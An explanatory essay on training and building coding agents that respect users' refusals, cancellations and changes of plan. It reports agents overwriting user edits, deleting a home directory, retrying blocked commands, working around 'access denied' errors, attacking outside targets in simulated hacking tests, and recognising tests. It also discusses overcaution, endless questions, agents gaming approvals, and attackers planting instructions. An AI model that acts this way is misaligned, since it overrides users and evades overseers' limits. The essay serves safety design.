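Logs of real use contain what people type. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found 751 cases in one month of a coding agent's records in which a new task began after an aborted turn. Anthropic's set of 52 overreaching actions, which came partly from permissions that employees had denied, is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can deny it. Logged denials also miss anything users didn't notice, and the log of an interruption doesn't record whether the user wanted to cancel the job or add to it, so someone has to read what came next to find out.

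Approvals are far more common than rejections, since users accept well over 90 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they are poor evidence of consent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. A model trained to treat their answers as correct would learn that the other 86.4 percent of those commands were fine. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's commands overreach, and that people reject 13.6 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command overreaches from 2 percent to 1.75 percent, while a rejection raises it to about 22 percent. Rejections are therefore much more useful for training than approvals, which add almost no information.

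Rewarding an agent for approvals could even make it worse, since it could earn reward by writing prompts that people accept without reading. It would be better to ask a sample of users shortly afterward whether they had wanted certain actions, and to record when people undo the agent's work. For example, if a user restores a file within a minute of the agent deleting it, that is fairly clear evidence that she didn't want it deleted.

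### OpenAI's training on conflicting edits

OpenAI has described training of this kind for Codex, its coding agent. The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, already had a separate section on destructive actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they found edits that the user had made while the model was working. An agent that finds an unexpected change in a file may take it for an error and restore its own version, which wipes out the user's work.

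When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, it included a simulated user who made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing, and built a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the model's system card, scores rose from 66 to 76 percent and then further.

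A user's edit isn't quite a refusal, but it shows what she wants, and an agent that overwrites it acts against her wishes. However, an agent that never reverted anything would earn the reward every time, even when the user typed "undo what I just did". Training would need a separate reward for reversing her edit when she wants that.

Later models still destroyed users' data in other ways. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that GPT-5.6 did so in a handful of cases when users had turned off its sandbox, which confines it to certain files. The model tried to overwrite a variable that held the location of a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the user's entire home directory. A reward for preserving edits would not prevent accidental deletions like this. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake" and responded by steering users towards safer permission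 modes and adding safeguards.

### Over-caution and endless questions

The most common worry about penalising missed refusals is that agents will become useless. An agent can avoid every missed refusal by never acting, and a heavy penalty on every action would push it towards that. The remedy is to scale the penalty to how hard the action is to undo. The table uses invented penalties and assumes a penalty of 1 whenever the agent fails to do something the user wanted.

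| Action | Penalty if the user didn't want it | How sure the agent should be |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft email | 0.1 | 9% |
| Book a table with free cancellation | 0.2 | 17% |
| Send an email | 10 | 91% |
| Delete files that have no backup | 100 | 99% |

A low threshold doesn't justify ignoring a clear refusal. If the user says "don't save a draft", the probability that she wants one is far below 9 percent. The threshold matters when her message is ambiguous, and saving a draft is then sensible.

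This approach depends on the penalty reflecting the action's actual effect. GPT-5.6 presumably treated the command that erased the home directory as a change to a temporary setting, so an agent judging reversibility itself would have classed the command as harmless. Developers can inspect the damage afterwards in training, but in real use the harness needs backups or its own list of dangerous commands.

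Developers should also score both missed refusals and missed requests when evaluating such training. Otherwise, a model that has only become more cautious will look like an improvement.

An agent can also protect itself by asking endless questions. If there is no penalty for asking, the agent gains by asking whenever it has the slightest doubt. The developer can penalize each question, as in the earlier calculations. With the figures for sending an email and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent should ask only when the probability that the user wants the email sent is between 5 and 99.5 percent. That wide range seems right for an action that can't be undone. For saving a draft, the range shrinks to between 5 and 50 percent.

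A fixed penalty for each question probably understates the harm of the twentieth question in an hour. Anthropic's testers became less attentive as prompts accumulated, so each needless question makes the user's later answers less reliable. The penalty should rise with the number of recent questions.

Developers can also write rules for when the agent must ask and train it to follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, included in the model's instructions, that requires the user's approval before actions such as certain purchases and messages. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often something went wrong.

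| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The policy made a very large difference to the older model's transactions and a smaller one to Astra's, perhaps because Astra's training had already made it careful without the policy. A company can also rewrite a policy in an afternoon, while changing a trained habit takes another round of training. But the table counts only unwanted outcomes, so an agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score very well.

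### Training that works only where it was practised

A more serious objection is that the training may not generalize. An agent trained on thousands of cancelled coding tasks may learn to honour cancellations only in coding tasks.

Research at Anthropic gives some reason to expect this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a very different activity from those in the test, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) likewise wrote that the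 lessons of alignment training often don't carry over, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov's results suggest adding training material about why a person's refusal matters, such as conversations in which the model advises someone whose assistant has kept working on a plan she dropped. Nobody seems to have tested this on cancellations, and doing so would take fairly few resources.

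OpenAI's results for Astra are more encouraging. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks during training, then built new tests to see whether the training generalised. One test begins just after an automatic reviewer in Codex has blocked a command and told the model not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get round the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried in 5 percent of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command.

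In a second test, the refusal was only implied, by an obstacle in the working environment such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent, although Astra had respected a reviewer's explicit "no" every time. OpenAI notes that the second test mostly involves low stakes, and an error message is a weaker signal than a direct instruction. Even so, one would expect this difference in Astra's behavior if the training had taught something narrower than respect for limits.

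The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Stating the limit made a large difference, as it did for the coding agents that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested. Astra also often asked the user for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some that it had identified as automated in its reasoning.

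Models increasingly recognise tests, so it is hard to know how far to trust any of these figures. In a simulation of 54,218 real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such signs. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

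### Making "no" a switch

Since training can't guarantee that a model will honour a refusal, many programmers would rather not leave the decision to the model. Some made this argument about the coding agent that asked "Shall I implement it?", received a "no" and started work. The harness had passed the "no" to the model as more text to interpret. They argued that the harness should instead block every action that changes anything when the user says no, so that the model couldn't edit a file whatever conclusion it reached.

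A switch would work no matter how poorly the model handles negation or what its training rewarded. Its setting would also survive context compaction, because the harness can store it outside the conversation.

Other programmers replied that people don't just answer yes or no. They want to say "why do you need this?" or "no, use the other library", and software has to interpret such replies to determine what to block. A harness that blocked everything after "no, use the other library" would be a nuisance, since the user wants the agent to proceed with a different plan. The harness also can't determine when a question is worth asking, so the model decides. And blocking file edits doesn't stop an agent from reading private files or running up a large bill.

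These replies are correct, but they don't defeat the argument, because the two mistakes a harness could make aren't equally bad. The harness can keep the switch off until the user gives an unmistakable yes, such as clicking an "approve" button. The model still uses what the user typed to revise the plan, but it can't turn the switch on. If it misreads "no, use the other library", the worst outcome is a bad proposal that the user can reject. The same rule would suit messages that arrive during the work. The harness could pause before the next action that changes something while the model works out what the user meant. If it resumed without her only when the action was easy to undo, most misreadings would cause only a short delay.

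The drawback is that she has to make an extra click whenever she types her approval in her own words. Over a long day, this could lead her to click reflexively again, which makes approvals worthless. The strict rule is probably best reserved for actions that are hard to undo.

A harness that blocks an action must also send the model a message. Claude Code returns the denial as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Sol's retries after a denial show why that instruction isn't enough by itself and why the harness must also check the next command.

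### When the switch leaks

Ordinary software can fail at this too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan set out four things a user would reasonably expect: nothing that needs approval happens while she is deciding, a rejected action never happens, an approved action happens only once, and nothing more happens after she sees that a run has stopped. None of the six frameworks met all four expectations.

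The most striking failure occurs when actions run in parallel. Suppose an agent asks to issue a refund and email the customer about it in the same step. The refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it and prompts the user, but the email is still sent. By the time the user clicks "reject", the customer has read that the money is on its way. Khan reproduced this in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth only offers review afterwards.

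Khan also found that some frameworks repeated an action when a paused run resumed, and that in others an action completed after the program had reported the run as cancelled. A user who saw "cancelled" would have no reason to check whether the action had gone through.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often models request such actions together. In Khan's tests, they did so up to 14 percent of the time, depending on the task, and live models running in unmodified frameworks leaked an action in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. But an attacker could trigger it by planting instructions that make the agent request both actions together.

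Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a program outside the framework that has to approve every action with an outside effect before it runs. It holds all of a run's actions while the user decides, discards the ones she rejects, and blocks duplicates and late arrivals from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each action. It works only if every action passes through it, so a single tool with its own internet connection would defeat it. It enforces the user's rejections but can't improve her decisions, so she still has to read the prompt.

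### Revoking the old work first

Another problem is that output from an old request can still arrive after the user changes plans. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to redesign part of a program, then asks it to keep the existing design while the model is still generating. The harness cancels the first request and sends a second, but the server may already have text from the first waiting in a queue. In 18 ordinary cancellations on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues counted 170 tokens of obsolete output that arrived after the change. If such tokens completed a tool call, a poorly designed harness could run it.

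Their system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a task a version number and attaches that number to everything the attempt produces. Its rule is "revoke first, preserve second", and it replaces old work in five stages:

1. It makes the new version the current one, so that the server rejects anything still arriving from the old version.
2. It stops the old version from starting more work and closes off its access to shared memory.
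3. It works out how much of the old computation is still valid. Both versions may begin with the same 50 pages of code, and the server doesn't need to process those pages twice.
4. It starts the new version from that point.
5. It clears away the remains of the old version in the background.

The order matters most in the first two stages. If the new version started before the server had revoked the old one, both could produce output for a while, and old work could overwrite memory the new version was using.

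RETIRE let no obsolete output through. It also produced the first token of the revised work a median of 17 percent sooner than cancelling and restarting, and added about 1 percent to the time for ordinary generation. The researchers then replayed the busiest two minutes of their month of records, in which 24 changes of plan came in three bursts. The standard server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and made progress on three of the nine final versions of the work, while RETIRE delivered none and made progress on all nine.

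In this rare case, respecting a user's change of mind also saves time, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. Stopping the old work sooner cut the wait by 5.6 percent on its own, and reusing the part that was still valid cut it by 10.3 percent. But a user who cancels outright has no new work to wait for, so she benefits only from having the old work stopped.

RETIRE also acts only after something else has decided that the old work is obsolete. If the harness holds her message in a queue, or the model takes "leave it" as encouragement, the version number doesn't change and the old plan stays valid. RETIRE controls only what the model's server produces, so the harness has to stop any tool call it has already started. A gate like Khan's could extend this idea to actions by checking each action's version number just before it takes effect, so that a booking from a plan the user had dropped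 would fail.
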